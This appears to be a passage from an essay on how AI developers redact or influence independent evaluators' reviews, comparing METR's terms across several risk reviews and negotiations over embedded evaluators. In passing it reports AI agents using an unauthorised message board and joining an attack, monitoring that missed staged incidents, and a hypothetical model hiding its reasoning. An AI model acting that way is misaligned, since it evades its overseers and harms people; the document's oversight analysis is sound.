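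Brackets mark changes to the report's wording but not to its emphasis. The authors say that they also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They were aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and say this affected some judgement calls. They stand by their substantive claims, including unflattering ones such as the finding that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack.

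### The redaction summary statement

The Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report both begin with what METR calls a redaction summary statement. In both, METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Wijk and colleagues explain that they first tried to agree with OpenAI on how to describe each redaction. If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on a description, the statement would have had to disclose that.

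This gives the public some protection with almost no risk to trade secrets. A company that wants to remove an awkward fact knows that the removal may lead to a warning at the top of the report. California's SB 53 requires more detail, with a description and justification of each redaction, but the developer writes these itself, whereas METR's statement is written by someone who has read the missing text and did not choose to remove it.

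However, the statement depends on what METR considers important to its own conclusions. Suppose a reviewer concludes that a model poses little risk because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, and the company then deletes a sentence disclosing that its monitoring missed three of ten staged incidents. The reviewer could truthfully state that the deletion did not affect the conclusion, because the conclusion did not rely on the monitoring. But a customer who planned to use the same monitoring would want to know about the missed incidents.

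In the Frontier Risk Report, METR says that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not consider these cuts important enough to mention. Its statement about the cuts covers only information that METR had seen, and a company would not need to redact a document it had never shared.

### Two reviews of one risk report

Readers may be missing material redacted from the company's own report as well as from the review. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, and METR had access to the unredacted version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, is based on that document alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments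 and did not alter any conclusion.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

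So a review with no redactions still relied on evidence that the public could not see. In the 2025 review, the withheld evidence had mostly supported Anthropic's argument. This time some of it counted against the company, and Anthropic allowed METR to say so. That is much better than an unexplained gap, because readers know that the examples exist and that they count against Anthropic, even though readers cannot judge how serious they are.

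In November, METR published a review of another section of the same risk report, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time METR had extensive unpublished data as well as the private report. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

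*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private report was less certain about the speed-up than the public one. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold, while its private report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

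The public statement may well have been accurate, since a speed-up of 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers little idea of how close to two the estimate was or how unsure Anthropic had been. Readers can see where a sentence has been blacked out, but not where it has been replaced with a more confident version. The public found out about this change because the reviewer had read both versions and could publish a comparison.

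METR's terms have varied considerably between projects:

| Review | What METR could see | Company's power over the text | What readers learned about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot risk report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal evidence and one staff interview | Review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement | METR's opinion of the cuts to Anthropic's report; no changes to the review |
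| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public answers from four companies | Each could redact its own information or leave silently | Only the cuts that METR considered highly relevant |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Messages and transcripts from a set period | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Some cuts marked in the text, plus a summary statement |
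| Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Unredacted risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it | Anthropic made no cuts to the review |
| Anthropic's research section, November 2026 | Unredacted risk report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether it had done so, and whether findings depended on it |

The terms did not improve steadily, since Anthropic had no right to approve the May report but could have vetoed the October one. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that Anthropic engaged them before it announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. Readers therefore still have to check what terms METR agreed to for each report.

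### Negotiations over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that he also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI said its assessors should have "editorial independence".

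Both companies privately sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds from the same report that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

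Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

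OpenAI's position could fit its promise, depending on what it counts as confidential. Anthropic's is harder to reconcile with Amodei's statement, because a right to approve a whole report is a form of editorial control even if the company uses it only to teach newcomers. That right might also have applied to Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture. If Anthropic treated Faculty as a new firm, the first evaluator to work under the September promise would have had less freedom to publish than METR.

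Companies have a serious reason to want some control over what an audit publishes. An evaluator who works inside a frontier developer will learn which training methods it uses, which ones failed and what it plans to try next. Just knowing that a method works can save a rival months of experiments. A company that wrongly removes a passage from a report can restore it later, but it cannot take back a secret that competitors have read. If the evaluator is a small non-profit, it could never pay for the damage.

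An honest evaluator could also reveal a secret by accident. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model began to hide its reasoning after the company trained it on corrected versions of its own transcripts. Safety researchers need to know this, but competitors would also learn how the company trains its model. An evaluator who is new to the company may not realise that the method is unusual, and often only people at the company can tell. This example is hypothetical, but another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that intellectual property and information about risk can overlap, which leads to arguments and redactions.

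The public also benefits from keeping some of these secrets. A leaked training method could help a less careful developer build a dangerous model sooner. And if companies could not protect their secrets, they would probably show evaluators less. METR itself considered Anthropic's 2025 review of its text reasonable because METR had seen such sensitive material.

These are good reasons to let a company delay publication while it checks a draft for secrets, but much weaker reasons to let it approve the conclusions. In the invented example, the evaluator could write that a change in training had made the model hide its reasoning, without naming the change. An adviser bound to secrecy could settle any dispute over the wording. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for arbitration would suit such disputes well.

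A company that decides alone what counts as a secret will also be tempted to define the term too broadly. Reuters points out that both companies are seeking enormous valuations, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed for a public share offering. A company about to sell shares has more to lose both from the leak of a valuable method and from an embarrassing finding.

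The negotiators also discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Observers could stop someone from copying a file, but they might also discourage employees from speaking candidly. METR's 2025 interview was one-to-one, which avoided this problem, perhaps intentionally. The limit on simultaneous work seems more reasonable, but it would make comparisons between companies harder because few people are qualified to do this work.

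The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum accepts intellectual property as a reason for redaction but wants every redaction to be temporary. Temporary redaction answers part of the trade-secret argument, because most methods lose their value as competitors catch up. The Forum also demands that evaluators have the right to speak to the company's board, which would help when a finding is too sensitive to publish but too important to leave with the managers responsible for it.

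OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors replaced promises with contracts. A contract can protect an evaluator's right to publish one report, but it may not ensure that the evaluator is invited back. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it, and that METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has acknowledged such ties and shares a research centre with some of those employees.

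METR's critical reviews of Anthropic are evidence that it will publish conclusions a company dislikes. But they do not settle the objection, because METR also admits that protecting its relationships with companies has affected what it writes. A longer contract would help. An evaluator with a fixed two-year term, which the company could end only for a serious breach, could publish a harsh report in the third month without losing access.
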